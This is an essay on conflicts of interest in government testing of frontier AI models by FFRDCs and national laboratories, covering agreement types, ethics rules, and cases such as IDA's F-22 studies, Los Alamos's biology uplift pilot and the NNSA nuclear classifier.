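Quillon might hesitate to show Tarnbrook its notes on how its model's safeguards work, because Tarnbrook could be planning to sell its own safeguards or advise one of Quillon's competitors. The Ashdown center has much less use for the notes because it cannot bid against Quillon to supply AI to the government or use privileged information to compete with Quillon elsewhere. Under the simplified Federal Acquisition Regulation text, a sponsor must also keep an FFRDC out of quantity production unless legislation authorizes it.

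This is a good argument for trusting an FFRDC with secrets. If the ban persuades Quillon to share more, the test should be better, because a tester who knows how a safeguard works can look for its weak points directly instead of trying thousands of prompts at random.

The argument has two weaknesses even on its own terms. The ban leaves the rest of Ashdown University free to compete, and the university could profit from Quillon's notes if they reached the robotics institute. An FFRDC can also have a commercial stake without selling anything itself. The Department of Energy's *970.1707-2 Purpose* lists transferring the department's technologies to industry "for further development or commercialization" as one purpose of reimbursable work. A laboratory that wanted a company to adopt its method for filtering dangerous answers would have a reason to report that existing methods fail.

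A more serious objection is that the ban deals with the wrong bias. It removes a reason for the center to treat Quillon too harshly, as a competitor would want to. But the main worry about tests of frontier models is that the tester will be too lenient, and the ban does nothing about that because the center can still depend on vendors.

The Ashdown center could comply with the ban and still depend on Quillon. Quillon could pay for some of the center's work, if the Energy Department allows it, and could lend the center the computing power to run its tests. Only Quillon can give the center its next model before release. None of this is competition, so a contracting officer who looked only for competition would find nothing wrong.

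The restrictions on outside work may reduce financial pressure slightly. Under the older Federal Acquisition Regulation policy, an FFRDC may work for others when the work is "not otherwise available from the private sector". If officials apply this strictly, Quillon can hire the center only for a test that no private evaluator offers, so Quillon cannot threaten to take the job to a more lenient one. But as long as testing is voluntary, Quillon could still decide against testing, and losing the work would matter to a center that had hired ten people to do it.

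### A laboratory that builds its own models

National laboratories also develop AI, and the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI, encourages them to. Suppose the Ashdown center trains a large model to help chemists plan experiments while testing Quillon's general-purpose model for biological and chemical risks.

Training the model does not break the ban, because the center is not bidding for a federal contract. Letting the Energy Department's own scientists use it does not break the ban either, even if the department then cancels 5,000 subscriptions to Quillon's chatbot. Quillon would have lost a customer to the center, but the center would not have competed with it in the regulation's sense. The center would break the ban if it offered the model when another agency requested proposals for AI assistants. It would also have a problem under the Energy Department's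 test if a chemical company paid it to adapt the model and an American AI company was offering the same service.

The outcome would be less clear if the center put the model online for anyone to download. The center would earn nothing and would not be seeking a contract, so the narrower ban would not apply. But if its engineers had used what they learned from testing Quillon's model to improve their own, Quillon could argue that they had used privileged information to compete with the private sector. The center's best reply would be that it was sharing public research, which is its purpose. Quillon's case would be stronger if the free model was good enough to replace Quillon's product.

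The center in this example has something like a rival product, so the argument that it is neutral because it has nothing to sell no longer works. Quillon has a reason to share less with the center. The testers have a reason, perhaps unconscious, to choose questions on which their colleagues' model does well. The risk is small if the center's model only predicts the properties of new materials, because Quillon is unlikely to lose users to it. The risk is much greater if the center publishes a ranking that includes both models.

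Banning the center from building models would be a bad solution, since people who have trained large models are probably better at finding flaws in other people's. A better solution would be to keep Quillon's confidential information away from the center's model-builders and have another laboratory do any comparison that includes the center's own model.

### Work that private evaluators could do

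Tarnbrook might have a different complaint, that the Ashdown center is taking its business. The center does not have to make a profit, and the government has already paid for its buildings and security clearances. If the center tested models at cost, Tarnbrook might have to close.

Tarnbrook's protection depends on who wants the test. It has the least when the Energy Department gives the job to its own center, because there is no competition to enter and the restrictions on outside work do not apply. Tarnbrook would have to object earlier, when the sponsor plans to set up the FFRDC or change its basic mission. The simplified Federal Acquisition Regulation text requires the sponsor to verify first that existing sources cannot meet the need. The sponsor must normally also publish a notice at least 90 days ahead and ask for comments. But the department could decide that AI testing fits the center's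 existing biosecurity mission, and it would then not have to publish a notice. Tarnbrook's next chance to object would be the periodic review, when the sponsor has to consider alternative sources.

If NIST or Quillon paid for the test, the Energy Department would have to decide whether the center was competing directly with Tarnbrook. The answer should depend on the type of test. Few private evaluators could handle classified information about nuclear weapons or work with dangerous pathogens, so a laboratory has a strong case for running tests that require either. Many more could check whether a chatbot reveals customers' passwords, and a laboratory should usually leave that work to them.

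The ban is harder to apply when a company and the center test for the same risk in different ways. Department of Energy regulations describe reimbursable work as a way to give outsiders access to special facilities and expertise "when private facilities are inadequate". Tarnbrook might offer a multiple-choice test for biological weapons risk, while the center could have biologists follow the model's instructions in a laboratory with harmless materials. Tarnbrook could say that the private sector already tests for this risk. The center could reply that Tarnbrook's test is inadequate because it does not measure whether the model helps anyone do the laboratory work.

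Protecting private evaluators helps neutrality somewhat, because organizations with different funders are less likely to make the same mistake for the same reason. But strict protection could also make testing less independent. If Tarnbrook gets most of its income from AI developers, moving a test there from the center replaces a federally funded tester with one funded mostly by developers.

If Quillon expected a hard test from the Ashdown center, it could hire Tarnbrook to do an easier one and then tell the Energy Department that the private sector was already doing the work. The official responsible would need to know enough about AI to judge whether Tarnbrook's test was an adequate substitute.

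## Who checks the outside ties of operators and their staff?

An FFRDC whose operator takes no money from AI companies can still employ people who own shares in one. A federal statute bars government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, so one who owned shares in an AI company and tested its model could be committing a crime. The statute does not generally cover FFRDC staff, who work for the operator. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008), in a summary quoted by Defense Industry Daily, found that few government ethics laws dealt with personal conflicts among defense contractors' employees.

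The limits on FFRDC staff come from the operator's contract and its own ethics policy, which the sponsor is supposed to oversee. In 2008, GAO reported that the Defense and Energy Departments told operators which personal conflicts their safeguards had to cover, while the policies of Homeland Security and of Health and Human Services lacked that detail.

### The admiral and the F-22

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that ran three FFRDCs for the Defense Department, had a strict conflict-of-interest policy, but its president broke it. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral, became president in November 2003. He also sat on the boards of EDO, which made missile launchers for the F-22 fighter, and Tyco, which made small electronic parts for the same plane. He held 31,787 EDO shares and stock options, according to the watchdog group POGO's *The "I" Doesn't Stand for "Independent"*.

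While Blair was president, IDA finished two studies of the F-22: a cost estimate in August 2005 and a savings study in May 2006. The savings study compared one three-year contract for 60 aircraft with separate annual contracts. The Air Force used it to tell Congress that the three-year contract would save about $225 million. In July 2006 the Washington Post reported Blair's ties to EDO, and three senators asked for an investigation.

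The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006) quotes IDA's policy at length. Its main rules were these:

- Employees had to avoid even the appearance of a conflict and to disqualify themselves from any work related to their outside interests.
- They were to approach outside work for any commercial enterprise "with great caution".
- Regular employees generally could not be directors or officers of a company that their work at IDA might affect.
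- Trustees could not vote on or discuss any IDA matter involving a company that they helped to run or owned shares in.

Blair listed both companies on his disclosure forms every year, and he discussed EDO with the committee that chose him as president. By his account, they agreed that he would stay out of studies involving the company. In December 2005 he stayed out of a study of roadside-bomb jammers, which EDO and a Tyco subsidiary both made.

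But he joined the senior review group for the F-22 cost estimate without consulting anyone at IDA. He told the investigators that the study was rather mechanical, that it would not examine EDO separately, and that a president ought to check the quality of an important study. He also thought EDO's stake was small. Its 2005 launcher contract was worth less than 3% of its annual sales.

The inspector general concluded that Blair had violated the policy. As president he could influence any study at IDA, so he should have disqualified himself from all work on the F-22, however small EDO's share of it.

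The inspector general also concluded that the breach did not affect either study. Six analysts who worked on both testified that Blair gave them no substantive guidance, and one of his speeches struck them as "booster-ish". They said that nobody had changed the savings study and that its figures matched their working papers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stepping Down Anyway* reports that an IDA researcher had also pointed out that the study found the Air Force's own savings estimate too high. That would be an odd result for a study biased towards the F-22's suppliers.

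This evidence is fairly good, but most of it came from people defending their own work. Blair's story also changed. The Post had reported him as saying that he was heavily involved in the savings study, and he later testified that he had confused it with the cost estimate. I would not be surprised if a sceptical senator remained unconvinced. A conflict causes trouble even when the work is sound, and in this case it took a federal investigation to establish that no one had slanted the numbers.

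The Air Force relied entirely on the savings study to show "substantial savings", one of six legal conditions for a multiyear contract. But the Pentagon had decided in December 2005 to seek that contract, about five weeks before it ordered the study.

IDA's general counsel collected the trustees' disclosure forms each year and summarized them for the chairman of the board and the president. Blair, as president, therefore received the summary of his own conflicts. The inspector general found that IDA's oversight was too weak to detect his failure to disqualify himself or to correct it at the time.

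Blair left EDO's board in July 2006, gave his shares to charity and forfeited his options in August, and resigned from IDA in September. The inspector general made no recommendations. The finding resurfaced in January 2009, when The Washington Times (2009) covered his selection to lead the US intelligence agencies.

### The Defense Department's rules since 2007

On January 26, 2007, two months after the inspector general's report, the Pentagon told the sponsors of all its FFRDCs to tighten their conflict rules. The order, the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Avoidance of Conflict of Interest* (2007), came after a review of every defense center found that some of their documents failed to meet minimum requirements. The order does not name IDA, so only the timing suggests that Blair's case prompted it.

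The Department of Defense sets out the current requirements in an instruction, *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), described here as amended in December 2019. They cover anyone who can make or materially influence findings that may affect outside interests, including chief executives, trustees, consultants and subcontractors' employees. Someone in Blair's position therefore could not argue that the rules were meant only for analysts.

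Each of these people should file an annual statement listing any financial interest of more than $15,000 in a single company, apart from diversified mutual funds. The center's ethics office must then confirm that the person has no direct or indirect interest that could diminish their objectivity.

Suppose an engineer leaves Quillon for a defense FFRDC and keeps $400,000 of Quillon shares. She must list them, and the ethics office could not properly let her test Quillon's model. The instruction does not require her to sell, so she could still test other companies' models. But a harsh report on a competitor might raise the value of her shares, so a careful ethics office would keep her off those tests too, or ask her to sell.

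An operator may replace the annual statements with a check for conflicts before each task. This could suit AI testing better, because a statement from January would not show shares that someone bought in March. But the check works only if the staff answer it fully and someone knows which companies a test could affect.

The 2007 order requires operators to have policies on financial interests, gifts and outside activities, but it does not ban consulting. Under a policy like IDA's, an evaluator who advised Quillon on weekends would have to stay out of any test that could affect Quillon, and the center might have trouble finding her enough other work.

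**Board seats.** A separate rule in the Defense Department's supplement to the FAR, DFARS *235.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, bars the department from funding an FFRDC if one of the center's trustees also sits on the board of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the department has approved the center's conflict policy. IDA's general counsel testified that the department had approved IDA's policies, which would explain why Blair could be an IDA trustee and an EDO director at once.

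The conflict provisions of the 2007 order and the 2018 instruction set no waiting period before an FFRDC employee joins a company whose product she has tested, and they do not specifically require her to report a job offer. An operator could treat job talks as a personal conflict, because the instruction's definition includes anyone whose objectivity others might reasonably doubt, but it would have to write that into its own policy. This gap is serious for AI testing because a job at a frontier developer may be worth more to an evaluator than any shares she owns, and it would not appear on her financial statement.

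The operator does most of the checking itself. It must report each conflict to the sponsor as soon as it identifies one, send a yearly list of conflicts and how it dealt with them, and audit its own compliance. The sponsor therefore sees mainly what the operator has found. If an operator overlooked a conflict, as IDA did, its list would omit it.

### RAND's president and Anthropic's Trust

The non-profit RAND Corporation operates three defense FFRDCs: the Army's Arroyo Center, the Air Force's Project AIR FORCE and the National Defense Research Institute. In 2023 RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was one of five initial trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

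Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body outside the company that elects some of its directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside lawyers on the project, describe the Trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as an attempt to make corporate governance serve safety as well as profit. Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested", meaning they do not gain when the company does.

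Blair owned shares that might rise if the Pentagon bought more F-22s, whereas trustees like Matheny had no such stake in Anthropic. Matheny also had more power over the company than it had over him, since he could help choose its directors. But he had a duty to promote Anthropic's stated mission, and he could learn things about the company that outsiders could not. Anthropic had committed to sharing the results of its tests for dangerous abilities with the Trust, according to a comment on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024).

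The Defense Department's rules probably did not forbid the role. The Trust elects directors but is not Anthropic's board, so the rule on board seats would be hard to apply. The annual statement covers financial interests, and an unpaid or modestly paid seat might not count as one. The broader duty to report personal conflicts is more relevant because it includes perceived conflicts. If a RAND defense center had been judging Anthropic's products, RAND should have reported the tie and kept Matheny out of the work.

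Matheny left the Trust in December 2023. Anthropic said he wanted "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to a quotation in another comment on Stein-Perlman's post. Resigning was a more complete remedy than recusal, which is hard for a chief executive who oversees all of an organization's work. Nothing in these sources suggests that he influenced a RAND study in Anthropic's favor or that anyone found that he broke a rule. He was still RAND's president in July 2026, according to RAND's *Leadership* page.

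Another initial trustee, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the government institute now called CAISI. Government institutes evidently recruit from the same small circle.

### The planned NIST award

The month Matheny left the Trust, RAND became part of a dispute over how NIST was choosing its research partners. NIST was setting up what is now CAISI and planned to fund outside research for it. On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about the plans, according to the Office of Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

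They objected that NIST had not been transparent and had announced no competition for the grants, as Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. They also doubted the quality of some outside research on AI safety. The letter did not name the intended recipients, but two people familiar with the plans identified RAND as one, according to another copy of the story, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023). The letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as an example of research that had failed peer review. RAND spokeswoman Erin Dick accused the committee of misrepresentation.

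The lawmakers mainly objected to NIST's procedure, and they would have had grounds to do so even if RAND had no ties to AI companies. But the ties make the procedure more important. In an open competition, NIST could have compared the applicants' outside interests as well as their proposals, and others could have seen why it chose RAND.

The conflict rules for FFRDCs would have done little here. The Defense Department's instruction lets an operator work for public bodies outside its FFRDC contracts, as long as the work creates no actual or perceived conflict for the center. Subpart 9.5 of the FAR covers contracts, so its procedure for identifying organizational conflicts would not have applied to a grant. NIST would have had to ask about Matheny's seat under its own grant rules. A recusal would have made sense if the project involved judging Anthropic's models, but the reports do not describe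 the planned research in enough detail to show whether it did.

Critics also pointed to RAND's links with wealthy donors who worry about AI risk. In a later example, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave RAND $6 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. He gave it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*. The foundation is not an AI developer, but one of its staff, Luke Muehlhauser, had sat on Anthropic's board. He had stepped down by the time of this gift, which followed an earlier one in July 2024. The Defense Department's instruction allows operators to work for non-profits, and a gift to RAND is not a personal financial interest of its president. A sponsor might still want to know about the gift before asking RAND to compare Anthropic with a competitor.

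### OpenAI's money for universities that run laboratories

The robotics grant to Ashdown University has a real counterpart. In March 2025 OpenAI committed $50 million in research grants, computing funds and access to its models to a group of 15 institutions, as OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) announced. An equal split would give each about $3.3 million, though OpenAI did not publish the shares. Three of the founding members have a part in running FFRDCs:

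- The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) operates Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department.
- Caltech manages the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA.
- Texas A&M University belongs to the Texas A&M University System, one of three organizations behind Triad, the company that operates Los Alamos.

The money is for the universities. At MIT, students and faculty can use it to train their own models and build applications. Texas A&M is spending its share on teaching people to use generative AI. The Texas A&M Institute of Data Science's *Texas A&M University Joins OpenAI's NexGenAI Consortium, Expanding AI Research and Education* (2025) presents membership as a sign of the university's standing in the field. OpenAI says the program is for research and education, and its announcement contains nothing about FFRDCs.

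MIT did not have to tell the Pentagon about the money. The Defense Department normally bars FFRDC operators from working for for-profit companies, but it exempts universities. To protect academic freedom, it also excuses them from disclosing activities unrelated to the FFRDC. This settles the question that Ashdown and the Energy Department could argue about under the FAR in the university's favor.

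The university must still avoid outside work that creates an actual or perceived conflict for its center, and the department may close the center if the university's other activities conflict with the center's public purpose. But a sponsor cannot assess a grant it does not know about, and closing Lincoln Laboratory over a few million dollars of computing credits would be far out of proportion. OpenAI announced this program, but a company could give the same amount to one university department without any publicity.

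The Pentagon's exemption does not apply to Caltech or Texas A&M as partners in other agencies' laboratories. Their duties depend on their agreements with NASA and the Energy Department, and on how those agencies read the FAR's disclosure requirement. Texas A&M is also less directly tied to its laboratory than MIT is to its own, because Triad is a separate company with two other members.

None of this shows that OpenAI has influence over the three laboratories. The testers at Lincoln Laboratory may never use the credits, and MIT has many other sources of money. The link would be closer if an MIT professor whose students depended on OpenAI's computing credits also advised Lincoln Laboratory on a test of an OpenAI model. The Defense Department's rules on personal conflicts would cover the professor as a consultant who could influence the findings. But the credits would belong to a university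 project and might not appear on a form designed mainly for stocks and bonds. The laboratory would have to ask directly about research support, and the professor should stay out of the test if OpenAI provided any.

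## What do national laboratories and AI firms promise each other?

OpenAI's credits for MIT went to the university without passing through Lincoln Laboratory. The Energy Department's laboratories also deal directly with AI companies. Since 2024 they have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, installed the same companies' models for their own scientists, and joined both companies in a large research program. Both sides tend to call all these arrangements "partnerships", but they involve several kinds of agreement, which leave testers with very different amounts of freedom.

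### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose Quillon wants the Ashdown center to examine its next model. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the two would do research together, and Quillon could contribute money but receive none. Under a contract for reimbursable work, Quillon would pay the center to do the work. A memorandum of understanding would record what the two hope to do, usually without binding either. The center could also buy access to the model, as it would buy other equipment.

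| | Who pays | Who owns the results | Who may publish | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRADA | The company may give money, staff or equipment; the laboratory may give anything except money | Negotiable, but the company gets an option on an exclusive license to the laboratory's inventions | Either side, though some results can stay secret for up to five years | The sponsor, normally within 30 days |
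| Reimbursable work | The company | Usually the company, with some rights for the government | Depends on the contract; the company can usually keep its results private | An Energy Department official |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually each side bears its own costs | Left to later agreements | Left to later agreements | The parties that sign it |
| Purchase | The laboratory | The company keeps its model and the laboratory keeps its findings | The laboratory, unless the license restricts it | The laboratory's purchasing staff, under department rules |

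The type of agreement could determine whether the public learns that a model is dangerous. If Quillon had ordered the test as a customer, it could probably keep a bad report private. The center would be freest to publish if it bought a license to the model, because it would owe Quillon nothing beyond the license terms, but it would see only the finished product. To get more access, it normally has to sign an agreement in which Quillon can ask for something in return.

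AI firms sometimes sell to the government at prices so low that the purchases are close to gifts. In August 2025 Anthropic offered its Claude models to all three branches of the federal government for $1, days after OpenAI had made agencies a similar offer for ChatGPT, Quartz reported. The buyer has more to lose than the company if such a deal ends, because the buyer's staff may build their work around a tool whose price the company can raise later.

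### What the CRADA law allows

Congress created CRADAs in 1986 to help companies use federal research, and in 1989 it extended them to contractor-run laboratories. The current law is section 3710a in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. It covers laboratories that the government runs and those that it owns but contractors run, such as the Energy Department's FFRDCs.

A laboratory may accept money, staff, services and property from its partner. In return, it may provide staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but no money. This is a sensible way to stop joint research from becoming a subsidy, but in AI testing it means that money can flow only from the developer to the tester. Quillon could pay the salaries of three evaluators at the center, send two of its own engineers and lend the computers.

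The law excludes purchases from the definition of a CRADA, so the center could not use one to buy Quillon's chatbot. It could still buy the chatbot under a separate contract while the CRADA was in effect.

The operator must send each proposed cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) to the sponsoring agency, which has 30 days to approve it, ask for changes or refuse. If the agency refuses or asks for changes, it must explain why in writing. Thirty days gives the Energy Department little time to discover that Ashdown University also has a robotics grant from Quillon. The agency may also waive the approval requirement. It must keep a record of its CRADAs, but section 3710a does not require it to publish them.

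If one of the center's biologists invents a better filter for dangerous answers during the project, the center must ensure that Quillon has the option of an exclusive license in a field agreed in advance. The government keeps a free license for its own use. It can make Quillon share the filter with other companies only in exceptional circumstances, such as a health or safety need that Quillon is not meeting, and Quillon can appeal that decision. Quillon's competitors might therefore have to do without a safeguard that taxpayers helped pay for.

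The operator may also pay the inventors from royalties. A biologist who earned money whenever Quillon sold a model with her filter would have a personal reason to rate the model as safe, so she should not test it.

The laboratory may never disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtains from its partner. The agency may protect the results of the joint work for up to five years, including from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, if they would have counted as confidential business information had the company supplied them. Since 2021, it has been able to extend this protection to as much as 30 years for information that needs longer to reach the market, such as nuclear technology.

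Suppose the center finds that Quillon's unreleased model gives step-by-step help with a pathogen. Quillon could argue that the finding is confidential business information because disclosure would hurt its sales. The Energy Department could reply that a danger to the public is not a trade secret, or that the law permits protection but does not require it. The wording does not clearly settle the argument. Companies replace AI models so quickly that a finding held back for five years would have little practical use.

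**Review of drafts.** Section 3710a does not give the partner a right to read publications in advance. But a laboratory that must protect its partner's secrets has good reason to show it the draft, and the Energy Department's model CRADAs have commonly given the partner 30 days to object. The danger depends on what the partner may object to. Quillon should be able to ask the center to delete a description of how a safeguard works. If it can also dispute the conclusion that the safeguard fails, it has a month to negotiate the wording of its own test result.

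Before using CRADAs, an agency must review the standards of conduct "for its employees" and ensure they cover likely conflicts, such as a former employee negotiating an agreement for a company. Most FFRDC negotiators work for the center's operator rather than the agency, so this provision does not clearly apply to them.

The Energy Department sets conflict-of-interest rules for its laboratories through its contracts. Its standard clause on technology transfer has for years barred an operator's employee from preparing, negotiating or approving a CRADA if she or a close relative has a financial interest in the partner, or if she is negotiating for a job with anyone who has one. The clause is stricter about job talks than the Defense Department's rule. But it applies to the people who arrange the agreement, and different people may later score the model's answers.

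The same clause requires fair opportunity, so an operator must take reasonable steps to advertise its openings for joint research and exclusive licenses. This does not apply to a specific idea that an outsider brings to the laboratory. If Quillon proposed the biology test, the center would not have to offer Quillon's competitors the same opportunity. The law also requires laboratory directors to give small companies special consideration, which would not help a frontier developer but might help a private evaluator like Tarnbrook.

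### Los Alamos and the red button

On July 10, 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced that it would work with OpenAI on what it called the first laboratory experiment with a multimodal frontier model, one that handles images and sound as well as text. Earlier studies had asked people to write plans, but this one would have them do harmless laboratory tasks that stood in for dangerous ones, with help from GPT-4o. The researchers would follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own system for judging which risks are serious. Neither side named the type of agreement or published its terms.

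The resulting pilot study appeared 17 months later. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) randomly divided ten volunteers, all Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory, into two groups of five. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use ChatGPT with o1, a text-based reasoning model.

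Each volunteer had about three days to put a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, make the bacteria produce proinsulin (which the body turns into insulin) and prepare a sample for chemical analysis. The materials were safe, but the researchers chose the task because a person making a biological weapon might need similar skills.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when three of five volunteers with ChatGPT and one of four without it managed to grow a colony of the altered bacteria and switch on production of the protein. After a second attempt, the ChatGPT group had four successes. The paper reports three for the other group, but the attempts it describes add up to two.

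These numbers are too small to show whether ChatGPT helped. If it made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favor would still occur about one time in four. The researchers acknowledge that the study could not give a statistically significant result. Experts also gave hints to stuck volunteers, which made it harder to tell what either group could have done alone.

The pilot was more useful for learning how to run such tests. The team first used a version of ChatGPT with video and audio, which kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The volunteers found the video and audio distracting and went back to text. o1 seemed to stop inventing buttons, but some people complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

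A later trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), was the largest and longest randomized study of its kind. Its results suggest that written biology tests overestimate how much AI models help beginners with physical laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Los Alamos had therefore chosen a good question, although its ten participants were too few to answer it.

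### OpenAI's model on a classified supercomputer

In January 2025, before the pilot was published, the laboratory greatly expanded its use of OpenAI's technology. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a new supercomputer about to move to a classified network. Scientists from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. In a second announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August 28 Venado was running o3, a newer model than the one in the pilot. Planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats".

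OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes the document behind the installation only as "an agreement", with Microsoft helping to carry it out. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory's announcements give its price, text or legal form. It could be a purchase, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) or something else. A purchase would have to follow procurement rules, including those on organizational conflicts of interest, while under a CRADA the laboratory could not pay OpenAI.

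OpenAI said it would help review how scientists used the model in nuclear security work, and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. It presented the new deal as building on the biology tests, and expected it to lead to more safety work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) noted that OpenAI also wanted to show that it was working with the new Trump administration.

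### Anthropic and nuclear weapons

Anthropic has dealt mainly with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons and sponsors the three weapons laboratories. A private company cannot easily find out whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because it is not supposed to know them.

Anthropic says that in April 2024 it became the first frontier developer to let NNSA and the national laboratories evaluate its models for nuclear risk. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) first reported the testing that November and noted that AI companies were racing to win government contracts.

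NNSA and Anthropic then built a safeguard together. According to Anthropic's August 2025 account, NNSA gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might be about making a nuclear weapon. The list's level of classification was low enough for Anthropic's staff to use it. The staff used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. They tested the classifier on several hundred invented prompts, and NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels.

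The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying. Almost no real conversations with Claude are about building a nuclear weapon, so even at a low error rate, false alarms could far outnumber true ones. Once Anthropic put the classifier to work, it wrongly flagged people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A further step that looked at several flagged conversations together cleared them.

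The test was also limited as a check on Anthropic because the company wrote the prompts, using examples from NNSA, for a classifier it had built from NNSA's list. That is a reasonable way to develop a safeguard, but an independent test would require NNSA to withhold some of its best dangerous questions from the company.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that, besides testing Claude, the two sides had been looking for ways to use it safely in top secret settings. NNSA was therefore a possible customer of the company whose model it was testing. It also sponsored the laboratories that took part, so the agency that would normally oversee a laboratory's conflicts of interest had a similar conflict itself. Anthropic and NNSA have called the arrangement a partnership but have not published an agreement, and Anthropic's account leaves out what the year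 of testing found.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Sharing it this way is fairer to competitors than an exclusive license would have been, though they would start from a design that fits Claude.

### A customer's quarrel reaches the testers

The relationship nearly ended in February 2026 for reasons unrelated to nuclear safety. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology over six months. An NNSA spokesperson confirmed that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

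The order threatened a lot of everyday work. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, and people at Lawrence Berkeley were also using or trying it. It is unclear whether the nuclear tests stopped.

In this case the pressure came from the government. A laboratory finding that spring that Claude was safer than a competitor's model would have contradicted the president, while a finding that it was dangerous would have supported him. The dispute about terms of use would have been less likely to affect the laboratories if they had only tested Claude and never used it. By October, however, Anthropic was again among the companies promising resources to the department's largest AI program.

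### The Genesis Mission

That program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists the organizations that had signed memoranda of understanding by December 18, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

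The memoranda vary. The head of one small company, Radical AI, told reporters that it "went back and forth" with the department to customize its memorandum, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. OpenAI's memorandum sets up a way to share information and leaves specific projects to later agreements, according to the company's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership that could affect all 17 national laboratories, but wrote only that it "seeks to provide" Claude and a team of engineers. None of these announcements includes the text of a memorandum.

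The sums promised grew quickly. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) reported that members of the Genesis Mission Consortium had promised more than $800 million in computing, AI models, expertise and direct funding. The consortium includes all 17 laboratories, and RTI International, a research non-profit, runs it for the department. Google Cloud (2026) pledged $40 million in AI use and cloud credits. On October 8 the White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026).

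OpenAI's pledge alone is larger than the $173 million that all FFRDCs received from businesses for research in fiscal year 2020. The comparison is rough, because some of the credits may go to universities or be spread over several years, and a credit costs the company less than its face value. But the old figures on business funding no longer reliably show how much the laboratories receive from AI companies.

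The department also required large teams applying for a share of a $293 million Genesis fund to include a private-sector partner, and encouraged small teams to do the same. Wilkinson reported that companies took part in more of the first 278 team awards than universities, laboratories or non-profits did. According to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026), the two laboratories lead 13 projects between them. A laboratory's partner does not have to be a frontier developer, since a maker of robots or chips would also count, but laboratories now have a new reason to stay on good terms with technology companies in general.

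### Terms that anyone can read

In this record, only the Genesis projects have detailed contract language that is public. The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a* is a model funding agreement between the department and a winning team. It leaves the division of intellectual property between company and laboratory to a separate project agreement. The laboratories' side appears in a July 2026 clause of the *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory in Illinois. Brookhaven National Laboratory has the same clause.

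Before work begins, the partners must sign a "Bridge Agreement" based on the law governing cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). In open projects, the agreement encourages them to publish, although press releases need the department's approval. In other projects, they may protect some of the data for up to five years, or longer if the department agrees. The government can still share the protected data confidentially with its other laboratories during that time, so a second laboratory could check work that the public could not.

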